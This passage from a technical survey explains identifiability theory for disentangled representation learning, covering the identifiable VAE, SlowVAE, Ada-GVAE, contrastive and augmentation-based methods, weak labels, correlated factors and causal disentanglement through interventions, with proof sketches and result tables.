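2. The mixing function is injective, so different factor values never give the same noise-free observation.
3. The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each factor are linearly independent on every set of positive size.
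4. There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u_nk, for which the square matrix L with columns λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) is invertible.

Suppose two models give the same distribution of x for every u, and assign the factor values z and z̃ to the same noise-free observation. Then

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where T(z) lists all nk statistics, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

The proof uses the same subtraction as time-contrastive learning. Noise blurs the distribution of f(z), and the first condition means that this blurring can be undone. The two models must therefore agree on the noise-free distributions as well. In the first model, the log-density of a noise-free observation is

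log vol J(x) + Σ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σ log Zᵢ(u) + λ(u)·T(z),

where vol J extends |det J| to the case of more observed variables than factors. The second model gives the same value through its own functions. Writing this equality for u_l and subtracting the equality for u₀ removes the first two terms on both sides, because they do not contain u:

(λ(u_l) − λ(u₀))·T(z) = (λ̃(u_l) − λ̃(u₀))·T̃(z̃) + b_l.

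Here b_l collects the normalising constants, which do not depend on x. Stacked, the nk equations give LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b. The fourth condition makes L invertible, so multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives the theorem's conclusion, and the third condition ensures that A is invertible. Because the Jacobians cancel, the proof needs no assumption about the shape of f beyond the second condition.

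Five factors whose mean and variance both vary have n = 5 and k = 2, so they require 11 suitable values of u. If only the variances vary, six are enough, while 100 factors with varying mean and variance need 201. Having that many different values does not guarantee that L is invertible. If the factors have mean 0 and u multiplies all their variances by the same number, the columns of L are proportional to each other, and adding more values of u does not help. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that L is almost surely invertible if the parameters λᵢⱼ(u) are random and independent of each other.

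### When the linear mixture disappears

Theorem 1 recovers the factors' statistics only up to a linear mixture. Two further theorems recover the factors themselves, up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. Theorem 2 applies if each factor has at least two statistics and the statistics and f are smooth enough.

The Gaussian case with two factors shows why a second statistic helps. When the mean and variance both vary, Theorem 1 implies that z̃₁ and z̃₁² are each a weighted sum of z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂², plus a constant. So z̃₁ = a(z₁) + b(z₂) for some functions a and b, and its square contains the product 2a(z₁)b(z₂). This product cannot appear in such a weighted sum unless a or b is constant, so z̃₁ depends on only one of the old factors.

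Theorem 3 covers factors with a single statistic, provided it is not monotonic. Gaussian factors with mean 0 and changing variance qualify because their statistic is z². For two such factors, z̃₁² = αz₁² + βz₂² + c. The left side takes every non-negative value and no others, so neither α nor β can be negative and c must be 0. If α and β were both positive, z̃₁ would be zero only at the point where both old factors are zero. But a smooth invertible map of the plane sends a whole curve of points to z̃₁ = 0, so one of the coefficients must be zero.

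If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change with u, their statistic is z, which is monotonic, and the factors can be recovered only up to a linear mixture. The rotation problem of the ordinary VAE returns. When the factors have variance 1, a rotation R changes only their mean vector, from μ(u) to Rμ(u). The rotated factors fit the data equally well at every u, so observing more values of u does not resolve the ambiguity. Linear ICA can resolve it only under an extra assumption, for example that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian when the data from all values of u are pooled.

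### The simulation and a correction

Khemakhem and colleagues generated Gaussian factors in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, mixed them with a neural network into five observed variables and added a little noise. They used the segment number as u. With five factors, the iVAE's MCC was above 0.95, while the ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors.

The three baselines did not use the segment number, so their failure is better evidence for the value of side information than for the iVAE as an algorithm. The iVAE was only slightly better than time-contrastive learning, which does use the segments. The parameters of each segment were also random, so the data met the fourth condition by design.

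Khemakhem and colleagues prove that training finds the right factors, given unlimited data, if the encoder can represent the true posterior exactly. The encoder in their experiments generally cannot do this when f is nonlinear, because it outputs Gaussians with independent coordinates.

Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed in the published paper that the result covers discrete observations, but they withdrew this claim in a corrigendum after finding an error in the proof. If x can take only a few values, many different factor values must lead to the same x, which violates the second condition. Their experiments with discrete data still suggest that recovery is possible, but they say this case needs a different kind of proof.

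### Sparse changes in natural video

The iVAE theorem requires many values of u because it assumes little about how u affects the factors. A more specific assumption about how the factors change over time can replace this requirement. Klindt, Schott and colleagues looked for such an assumption in real video in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). They measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames of YouTube clips and footage from a car. Most changes were tiny, but a few were large.

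"Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding" models the change Δ in each factor between video frames with a density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α). A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values make the changes sparser. Measurements of object motion in natural videos fit best with α near 0.5. The paper's theorem assumes independent Gaussian factors in the first frame, sparse changes with α below 2 and an injective mixing function. Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of frame pairs recovers the true factors, up to order and sign.

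The proof first argues that a map between two such sets of factors must preserve lengths and distances, which leaves only rotations and reflections. Sparsity then determines the axes. With α = 1, the probability of a change depends on the sum of the absolute changes in each factor. If only the square's size changes, by 1, this sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the same change becomes 0.71 in each of two factors, and the sum is 1.41. With α = 2, the probability depends only on the length of the change, which rotation preserves, so the rotation could not be detected.

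Klindt and colleagues built a VAE on this model, SlowVAE, and compared it with permutation-contrastive learning and with Ada-GVAE, a method of Locatello and colleagues for pairs of related images. The average MCC over ten seeds was as follows:

| Test data | SlowVAE | Ada-GVAE | Permutation-contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, uniform changes | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| dSprites, sparse changes | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
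| Simple shapes moving as in YouTube clips | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

SlowVAE did best on the pedestrian outlines, but it had no advantage on the shapes that moved like objects in the YouTube clips. It also did well on uniform changes, which violate its assumptions, so the theorem cannot fully explain its results.

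Klindt and colleagues list many ways in which their tests depart from the theorem. The theorem requires the model to use the true α and λ, but they set α to 1 for convenience. In real video, changes in position and size depend on each other, and when one object hides another, the mixing function is not injective. They chose the remaining settings without labels, using UDR scores, and kept them the same across 13 data sets, which is a practical strength.

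### When the side information is itself hidden

Sometimes the factors' distribution varies between groups, but nobody has recorded which group each observation belongs to. If the factors are Gaussian within each group, their overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, and the group number acts as a hidden u. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues proved in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) that the factors can still be identifiable if f is piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant within each of many regions. This is the case in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

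The proof relies on Gaussian mixtures having analytic densities, which means the density in any small region determines it everywhere. In a region where f is affine, the data look like an affine copy of the factors' mixture, and that part of the data can be enough to reconstruct the whole mixture.

Kivva and colleagues prove a hierarchy of results. The weakest identifies the distribution of the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If f is injective, it is also identifiable up to an affine map. A further assumption about the mixture reduces the ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting. In the two-hour recording, for example, the two groups have variances (1, 1) and (4, 1). Requiring the factors to be independent within each group rules out any rotation that mixes them, even if nobody knows which hour each observation came from. The number of groups can also be unknown,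 and the two weaker results allow the factors to depend on each other.

With a single group, the model is an ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder. The theorem then identifies the factors only up to an affine transformation, such as the familiar rotation of Gaussian factors.

Like linear ICA, these results avoid the impossibility theorem by restricting f, since the rival f∘m⁻¹ is generally not piecewise affine. Kivva and colleagues stress that their models can approximate any distribution, but this flexibility weakens the guarantee in practice. A large enough ReLU network can approximate the rival arbitrarily closely, so an entangled model can fit a finite sample almost as well as the true one unless something else limits the network's size.

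### Fewer values of u and finite samples

Recent work has reduced the number of values of u needed by adding structure to the mixing function. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) considers observed variables that influence one another without cycles, each with its own hidden noise source. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that such a causal model can be treated as ICA, with the noise sources as the factors. The data come from several environments, which have different noise distributions but the same causal mechanisms. Data from one base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify which variables influence which, regardless of the number of variables. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments are also enough to identify the mixing function.

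This helps with variables that may influence each other directly, such as prices or the activity of brain regions, but not with images, because pixels do not cause one another. For mixing functions without a causal order, theorems still tend to require a number of values that grows with the number of factors. For example, one result in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) assumes 2N + 1 suitable values for N factors.

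Other papers study what can be recovered from a finite sample. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies how many samples nonlinear ICA with side information needs. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) analyses ReLU networks trained on data from several environments. In the base environment, the factors are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Each other environment shifts the mean of one factor.

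The iVAE cannot separate Gaussian factors when only their means shift. Mean shifts are enough here because Aragam and colleagues fix each environment's prior in advance, so the model does not have to learn which factor each environment shifts or by how much. A rotated model would need shifts along diagonal directions, which the fixed priors rule out. The guarantee thus depends on unusually detailed side information.

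Under their stability theorem, if the fitted model's data distribution is close to the true one in every environment, the fitted decoder must be close to the true decoder on average. Identifiability alone does not imply this, since it concerns only exact fits. The decoder's error shrinks to zero as the fit improves, but the theorem does not give a rate, so it cannot be used to calculate how much data to collect.

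Once the decoder is accurate, the model can also generate data from combinations of shifts that never occurred in training. For example, if the factors are size and position, a model trained only on the base environment, one with a larger average size and one with a position further to the right could still generate squares that are both larger and further right.

### An assumption about quantities nobody observes

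The main objection to these theorems is to the condition that u must affect the factors in enough different ways. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner concede that this is their only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. The condition describes the distributions of the hidden factors, so we could check it directly only if we already knew those distributions. In simulations, researchers avoid this problem by choosing the distributions themselves. In a real recording, they can choose what to use as u but not how it affects the factors.

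A plausible u may also leave some factors unaffected. For instance, the time of day changes the colours in a street scene, but perhaps not the positions of the buildings. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that time-contrastive learning can still recover the factors that vary between segments when others stay constant. But the user must know how many factors vary in order to choose the number of outputs.

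The data allow a partial check of the fourth condition. In the iVAE model, we can estimate the differences between log-densities at different values of u from x alone, as time-contrastive learning does. The number of linearly independent differences, not counting constants, equals the rank of the parameter differences that make up L. If this number stays below nk however many values of u we add, the condition fails.

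Passing this check would not show that the learned factors are the true ones, because the calculation assumes that the factors are independent given u and that we know n and k. Dependent factors can produce just as many independent differences if u acts on quantities that combine several factors, such as the product of size and brightness.

If the segments are very similar, L can be invertible but nearly singular. Multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ, as the proof does, then turns small errors in the estimated densities into large errors in the factors.

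## Learning from pairs, augmentations and a few labels

Side information such as a time stamp identifies the factors only if their distribution varies with it in enough ways, and nobody can observe directly whether it does. It is often easier to say how two observations relate. For example, a photographer can take two pictures of the same person in different light, and an annotator can tell which of two squares is larger without measuring either. Researchers call this kind of information weak supervision because it gives less than a label for every factor in every image.

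Early methods of this kind had no guarantee of separating the factors. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) used pairs of images labelled with which factor had changed, but not by how much. A model trained to reconstruct the images could still fail to separate the factors if its representation had too many dimensions. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what each kind of supervision guarantees in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*.

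### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose coordinate 1 of a model is meant to hold the square's size. The coordinate is *consistent* with size if fixing it keeps the size fixed, however the other coordinates change. It is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes only the size. A coordinate disentangles a factor if it has both properties.

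A coordinate can be consistent with a factor without being restricted to it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a square's size and position are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the screen wraps around, so that a square leaving on the right returns on the left. A model stores the size in coordinate 1 and the position minus the size, also wrapped, in coordinate 2. Coordinate 1 is consistent with size but not restricted to it, because changing coordinate 1 while coordinate 2 stays fixed also moves the square. Changing only coordinate 2 moves the square without resizing it, so coordinate 2 is restricted to position, but it is not consistent with position because the position also depends on coordinate 1.

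Labels for size cannot rule this model out. Its second coordinate is uniform and independent of the first, so the model reproduces the joint distribution of images and size labels exactly. Shu and colleagues proved that the same holds in general:

| What the learner receives | Guarantee for the matching coordinate |
|---|---|
| Labels for one factor | Consistent |
| Pairs of images that share the factor | Consistent |
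| Pairs ranked by the factor | Consistent |
| Pairs in which only that factor changes | Restricted |

The theorem assumes that the model matches the distribution of images and supervision perfectly, and that an image determines all its factors. The factors need not be independent. For pairs that share a factor such as size, the theorem holds because the model produces its own pairs by keeping coordinate 1 and redrawing the rest. If the two images in each real pair always have the same size, those in each of the model's pairs must too, so redrawing the other coordinates never changes the size.

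The guarantees combine, so if coordinates 1 and 2 together are consistent with colour and size, and coordinates 2 and 3 with size and position, then coordinate 2 is consistent with size. If every coordinate is consistent with its own factor, every coordinate is also restricted to it, because no coordinate can influence another's factor. Pairs that share each factor in turn are therefore enough for full disentanglement.

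Shu and colleagues tested this with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Models trained with pairs for every factor had consistently high scores on five data sets. They also trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each for only consistency or only restrictiveness, on one factor or a few. The two properties were still strongly correlated. The supervision did not guarantee this correlation, so it must have come from the networks' inductive bias. They think the correlation misled earlier researchers into believing that labels for a factor are enough to disentangle it.

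### Pairs that share unknown factors

All these schemes require someone to know which factor a pair shares. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* removes this requirement. The first image has factors z₁ to z_d. The second has the same values for a random subset S of them, and the other k are resampled, as when some joints of a robot arm move between two video frames and others stay still. The pair can also be read as a scene before and after an intervention. The learner observes both images but not S.

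The identifiability theorem has four conditions:

1. The factors are independent and continuous, and the redrawn values come from the same distributions as the originals.
2. The mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
3. The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
4. For each factor i, two independently drawn shared sets have a positive probability of overlapping in i alone.

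Any model that has this structure and reproduces the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors, up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one separately.

If the factors are colour, size and position, and exactly one changes within each pair, the learner needs three coordinates, exactly two of which stay the same within each pair.

- If only position changes, the two coordinates that agree cannot depend on position.
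- If only colour changes, the two that agree cannot depend on colour.
- These cannot be the same two coordinates. Both would then depend on size alone, and the representation could not hold all three factors.
- Two different pairs of coordinates chosen from three have exactly one in common. That one depends on neither position nor colour, so it holds size.

The same argument isolates colour and position. A model that replaced colour and size with two mixtures of them would fail, because a change in colour alone would alter both mixtures and leave only one coordinate the same across the pair. But if colour and size always changed together or not at all, the pairs could not rule out such mixtures.

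The fourth condition is stricter than necessary. With four factors and one change per pair, any two shared sets have at least two factors in common, so the condition fails. The conclusion still holds because the proof also separates the changed factors from the shared ones, which isolates any factor that changes alone.

The practical algorithm, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know k:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussians for each coordinate.
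2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest divergence, and treat the coordinates below it as shared.
4. Give both images the same Gaussian for each shared coordinate, with the average mean and the average variance.
5. Decode both images and train with the β-VAE objective.

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.3 and 8, the threshold is 4.05, and the method averages each of the first two coordinates across the two images. After averaging, a shared coordinate cannot encode any difference between the images. If it had encoded part of a factor that changed, the reconstruction gets worse.

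The experiments compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 models trained on single images with the six objectives of the earlier 12,000-model study. The number of changed factors varied at random from pair to pair. The median DCI disentanglement scores were:

| Data set | Best of six unsupervised objectives | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 |
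| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The gain was large on Shapes3D and Cars3D but negligible on SmallNORB, where Ada-GVAE's median FactorVAE score (0.56) was also lower than that of one of the unsupervised objectives (0.68).

Training on pairs also largely solved the problem of choosing a model. The researchers chose models by their reconstruction error on the pairs, without any labels, and these were competitive with unsupervised models chosen using full labels. Ordinary reconstruction error had been unreliable for this. The error on pairs is probably more informative because it is measured after the averaging step, which penalises entangled coordinates.

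The method depends on most factors staying the same. It worked best when one factor changed per pair, and its scores fell towards those of an ordinary β-VAE as more changed. Even if every factor changes, the threshold rule still treats at least one coordinate as shared. Wrong information about which factors are shared is worse than no information. A related method, GVAE, is given the list of shared factors, and it did significantly worse when several factors had changed but the list treated only one of them as changed.

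The MPI3D images are real photographs, but the researchers used the known factor values to pair them. In natural video, a factor may drift slightly in every frame instead of staying fixed. On Klindt and colleagues' pedestrian outlines, Ada-GVAE did worse than SlowVAE, whose model allows for such drift.

### Contrastive learning as inversion

Contrastive learning uses pairs without a decoder. It trains an encoder to give similar representations to two related images, called a positive pair, and dissimilar ones to unrelated images. For an image x, its partner x̃ and M random images x_j, the common InfoNCE loss is

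−log [ e^{r(x)·r(x̃)/τ} / (e^{r(x)·r(x̃)/τ} + Σ_j e^{r(x)·r(x_j)/τ}) ],

where τ is a constant and r(x) normally has length 1.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss can recover the factors. They assume that the factor vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere and that the mixing function is injective. Given z, the partner's factors z̃ must have a density proportional to e^{κ z·z̃}, which is highest at z and falls off equally in all directions. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. The proof has three steps:

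1. As M grows, the loss approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of z̃ and the encoder's implicit one, which is proportional to e^{r(x)·r(x̃)/τ}.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so r(x)·r(x̃) = τκ z·z̃ for every pair of images.
3. A map that preserves dot products up to a constant is a rotation or reflection with a change of scale.

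The rotation remains because the partner's density has no preferred direction. A second theorem covers factors that fill a convex region such as a box. If the partner's density depends, for example, on the sum of the absolute changes in the factors, and the loss uses the same distance, the factors are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. Sparse changes in video also fix the axes, because their density has preferred directions.

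Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory on 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of an object under a spotlight that vary in ten factors. When they drew partners as the theory requires and confined the encoder's output to a box, R² was 0.97 and the MCC was 0.98. The partners differed by Gaussian changes, which alone would identify the factors only up to a rotation, so the edges of the box probably fixed the axes. Without the box, R² was still 0.96 but the MCC fell to 0.55, so the encoder had found the factors but mixed them.

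R² fell to 0.66 when representations had length 1, as practitioners normally use, because a box of factors does not fit onto a sphere. It fell to 0.46 when standard image augmentations also supplied the partners. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning succeeds in applications because it approximately inverts the generating process, but the augmentation test, their closest to those applications, supports this explanation least.

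The results fit the theory better on the pedestrian outlines. For frames 0.05 seconds apart, a contrastive loss based on absolute changes reached an MCC of 0.77, against 0.66 for SlowVAE. For frames 0.15 seconds apart, the two scored almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. Contrastive losses that assumed Gaussian changes scored between 0.58 and 0.68.

### Why augmentations separate blocks

Practitioners usually create a positive pair by cropping, flipping or recolouring one image in two ways. They choose these augmentations to leave some properties unchanged, whereas Zimmermann's theorems let every factor change. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the factors into content c, which never changes within a pair, and style s, which may.

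The theorem assumes that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, the factor density is positive almost everywhere, and each style factor has some chance of changing. The factors may depend on each other, and content may influence style. The encoder must give both images the same representation while spreading the representations of different images as widely as possible (formally, maximising their entropy). InfoNCE does roughly this when M is large. The representation then equals h(c) for some invertible function h, so it contains everything about the content and nothing else.

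The representation excludes style because an encoder that depended on it would sometimes represent the two images differently. The content factors stay mixed because all of them, and therefore any function of them, are the same in both images of every pair. The proof that the objective can reach its optimum uses an encoder built by applying the Darmois construction to the content, so an encoder that entangles the content factors can be optimal. Ada-GVAE avoids this only because the sets of factors its pairs share vary and overlap, while a fixed set of augmentations always leaves the same factors unchanged.

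In a simulation with five content and five style factors, the representation predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98. It predicted style with an R² of 0.07 when style was independent of content, and 0.80 when content influenced style, because much of the style could then be inferred from the content.

Real augmentations are harder to describe in these terms. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered objects of seven classes and measured which factors survived. The figures below are accuracy for the object's class, where guessing gives 0.14, and R² for the other factors:

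| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crop | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crop and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With cropping as the only augmentation, the encoder's representation kept no information about the object's class. The encoder could probably tell images apart by background hue alone, until colour distortion removed that shortcut. Changing positions in the rendering program instead of cropping preserved the class completely. A crop evidently changes more than position, and users cannot tell from an augmentation which factors it will preserve.

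### Class labels as weak supervision

A class label also relates images, by grouping those that have something in common. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that an ordinary classifier can recover factors it has no labels for. They assume that each class has a centre v on the unit sphere, and that the factors of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v.

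For two equally common classes a and b, the log ratio of their probabilities given an image is κ(v_a − v_b)·z. A classifier with a linear last layer, whose weights for the two classes are w_a and w_b, computes this log ratio as (w_a − w_b)·r(x), up to a constant factor. If the classes are numerous and spread out enough, these equations imply that r(x) equals z up to a linear map. Time-contrastive learning uses the same subtraction, with segments of a recording in place of classes.

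The proof does not depend on what the labels mean. It starts from DIET, a method that gives every training image its own label, and covers normal classification as a special case. This could explain why linear classifiers can read so many properties from networks trained only to name objects. Reizinger and colleagues ran experiments on simulations and standard disentanglement data sets, and also examined networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The true factors behind those photographs are unknown, but linear models could decode stand-ins for them from the networks.

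The result on photographs is consistent with the theorem but does not test its assumptions. Real classes do not scatter equally in all directions; bananas, for example, vary little in colour, while cars vary a lot. The log ratio between two such classes is generally not linear in z, so the argument fails. Even when the argument holds, it guarantees recovery only up to a linear map.

### How few labels are enough

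Labels for the factors themselves are more informative, and a small number may be practical to collect. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four data sets, using 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D.

They first used the labels only to choose among models trained without labels. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed on 100 labelled images, ranked the models in much the same order as most scores computed on 10,000 test images. The SAP score was less reliable with so few labels, partly because it requires training a classifier for each factor, which is hard with 100 labels on Cars3D because it has 183 types of object.

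They then trained on 90% of the labels, with a penalty for any mismatch between a coordinate and its label, and used the rest to select models. With 100 labels, this beat using labels only for selection in 70.5% of comparisons across scores and data sets. Networks trained only on the labelled images did worse than methods that also used unlabelled ones.

The labels did not have to be precise or entirely correct. Training with them still won 64.8% of comparisons when each factor's values were grouped into at most five bins, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When only two factors were labelled, the approaches tied with 100 labels, and training with the labels won 62.6% of comparisons with 1,000. The researchers advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

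The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because the learner observes some factor values. The labels also determine choices that the images leave open, such as whether to describe a rectangle by width and height or by area and aspect ratio. But someone has to know the relevant factors before labelling them, and in these data sets the designers had already chosen them.

### Correlated factors

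The experiments with few labels and with pairs used independent factors. But real factors are often correlated, as height and foot length are in people. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved that if the true factors are dependent, a VAE with an independent prior can match the data distribution only if its representation is entangled.

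A disentangled model would draw height and foot length independently, and so generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. Suppose both factors are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference, rescaled, are independent, so an entangled model that uses these as coordinates fits perfectly. The disentangled model therefore fits worse than an entangled one here, although it would fit at least as well if the factors were independent.

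Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them on data with one correlated pair of factors. In one set of 180 models, object size in Shapes3D was strongly correlated with viewing angle. Even the model with the best DCI score mixed these two factors in two coordinates. One coordinate varied along the direction of the correlation and the other varied across it, much like the sum and difference of size and angle.

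Weak supervision can correct this. A few labels were enough to realign the coordinates after training, and training Ada-GVAE on pairs also helped separate the factors. A pair in which the viewing angle changes and the size does not is direct evidence that the two can vary separately. Such pairs are not always available. Träuble and colleagues note that in fairness applications, it may be impossible to change a person's sex or race while keeping everything else the same.

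Even complete labels are not enough if the training objective requires the parts of the representation to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that no representation can store correlated factors in independent parts, so penalising the information that the parts share makes the representation less accurate. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. The coordinates for height and foot length may be correlated, but once the true height is known, the height coordinate should give no further information about the foot length coordinate. Representations trained this way performed better when the correlation changed between training and testing.

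## Causally related factors and interventions

Factors are often correlated because one influences another, as altitude influences temperature. Yet they are separate quantities, since heating a mountain hut changes its temperature but not its altitude. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces independence with causal autonomy, meaning that one could intervene on each factor separately. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors from observations, along with a graph of which factors influence which.

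### Causal models of hidden factors

A structural causal model, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define it, computes each factor from its direct causes and a noise term:

z_i = g_i(causes of z_i, ε_i).

The function g_i is the factor's mechanism, and the noise terms are normally independent of each other. Arrows from causes to effects form the causal graph, which must not contain a cycle. The joint density is the product of the terms p(z_i | causes of z_i), so independent factors are the special case of a graph without arrows. A mixing function f turns the factors into observations, as before.

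Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, separate two questions about a model with causally related factors: whether the data determine the factors, and whether they determine the graph, since answering one does not settle the other. Even if altitude (z₁) and temperature (z₂) could be measured directly, an arrow in either direction would fit the data, because p(z₁) p(z₂|z₁) = p(z₂) p(z₁|z₂).

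Interventions can help with both questions. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, as a thermostat does when it sets a hut's temperature without regard to altitude. A soft intervention only alters the mechanism. Insulation, for instance, might halve the effect of altitude without removing it. (Komanduri and colleagues reserve "hard" for fixing a factor at a constant, and use "perfect" for the broader case in which the factor may still vary at random.)

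Researchers call the data collected under one set of mechanisms an environment, and usually assume that all environments share the same mixing function. Unlike paired images, observations from different environments need not be matched one to one. This is useful in biology, where sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after an intervention.

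### The rank argument

Squires and colleagues solved the case in which the mixing function and the mechanisms are all linear. Suppose that altitude z₁ and temperature z₂ have mean 0 and, in suitable units,

z₁ = ε₁
z₂ = −z₁ + ε₂,

where both noise terms have variance 1. Two sensors each record a different, unknown weighted sum of z₁ and z₂. If the noise is Gaussian, one environment is not enough to find the factors, because a model with the independent factors z₁ and z₁ + z₂ fits equally well.

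The solution compares the inverse covariance matrix Θ of the observations across environments. The quantity xᵀΘx equals the sum of the squared noise terms, each scaled to variance 1, which in the example is z₁² + (z₁ + z₂)². Each scaled noise term is a weighted sum of the observations, vᵢᵀx, so

Θ = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_d v_dᵀ.

An intervention on factor i replaces vᵢ with another vector wᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. The difference between the two environments is therefore

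Θ′ − Θ = wᵢwᵢᵀ − vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each of these two terms has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, so the difference has rank at most two. If factor i has no causes, its noise term is a rescaled copy of the factor both before and after the intervention. The vectors vᵢ and wᵢ are then parallel, and the difference has rank one.

| Environment | xᵀΘx in terms of the factors | Change in the inverse covariance of (z₁, z₂) | Rank |
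|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | z₁² + (z₁ + z₂)² | – | – |
| Altitude varies more (variance 4) | z₁²/4 + (z₁ + z₂)² | [[−0.75, 0], [0, 0]] | 1 |
| Thermostat (hard) | z₁² + z₂² | [[−1, −1], [−1, 0]] | 2 |
| Insulation (soft) | z₁² + (0.5z₁ + z₂)² | [[−0.75, −0.5], [−0.5, 0]] | 2 |

The sensor readings give these matrices in other coordinates, but the ranks are the same. Squires and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works from causes to effects:

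1. Find an environment whose difference from the baseline has rank one. The intervention there acted on a factor without causes, and each row of the difference is a multiple of the weights that compute this factor from the observations.
2. Project the directions found so far out of the remaining differences. If the rank of a difference falls to one, it belongs to a factor whose causes have all been found.
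3. Repeat until every factor has a place in the order.
4. Use the hard interventions to separate each factor from its ancestors, which are its causes, their causes and so on.

In the example, the first step finds altitude, but the learned temperature factor could still be z₂ + c·z₁ for any c. While the thermostat is on, the covariance of this sum with altitude is c, so only c = 0 makes the two independent.

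The user does not need to know which factor each intervention acted on. The user also does not need to know the number of factors, because it equals the rank of the covariance matrix.

### How many interventions are enough

With a baseline and one hard intervention on each factor, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale, and so is the graph. Squires and colleagues prove that fewer interventions are not enough in the worst case. If only the altitude changes, z₁ + z₂ remains independent of z₁ in both environments, and a model with no arrow fits all the data. If the only intervention is on the thermostat, the rank of two shows which factor has a cause, but preliminary calculations suggest that the factors themselves remain ambiguous. When researchers can measure all the variables directly, d − 1 interventions are enough to find the graph, one fewer than when the variables are hidden.

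Soft interventions leave more ambiguity about the factors. If the intervention is insulation instead of a thermostat, any sum z₂ + c·z₁ could be the temperature, because every such sum also depends linearly on altitude, with a coefficient that changes from c − 1 to c − 0.5. One soft intervention on each factor identifies every factor's ancestors but not always its direct causes. With three factors, for example, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether the first influences the third directly or only through the second.

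A soft intervention that changes only the amount of noise is even less informative. It would only rescale (z₁ + z₂)², so the difference would have rank one and temperature would seem to have no cause.

Matrices estimated from finite data almost never have exactly rank one. Squires and colleagues treat a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. In simulations with five factors and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000. When they took the model's parameters from a study of 90,000 cancer cells, the effects were weaker, and they simulated between one million and 100 million samples.

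### Nonlinear mixing

Covariances are no longer enough if f is nonlinear, but log-densities still are. Subtracting the log-density of one environment from that of another removes the Jacobian of the mixing function, as in the proof for the identifiable VAE. It also removes every mechanism that the two environments share. If an intervention changes only factor i, what remains is

log p′(z_i | causes of z_i) − log p(z_i | causes of z_i),

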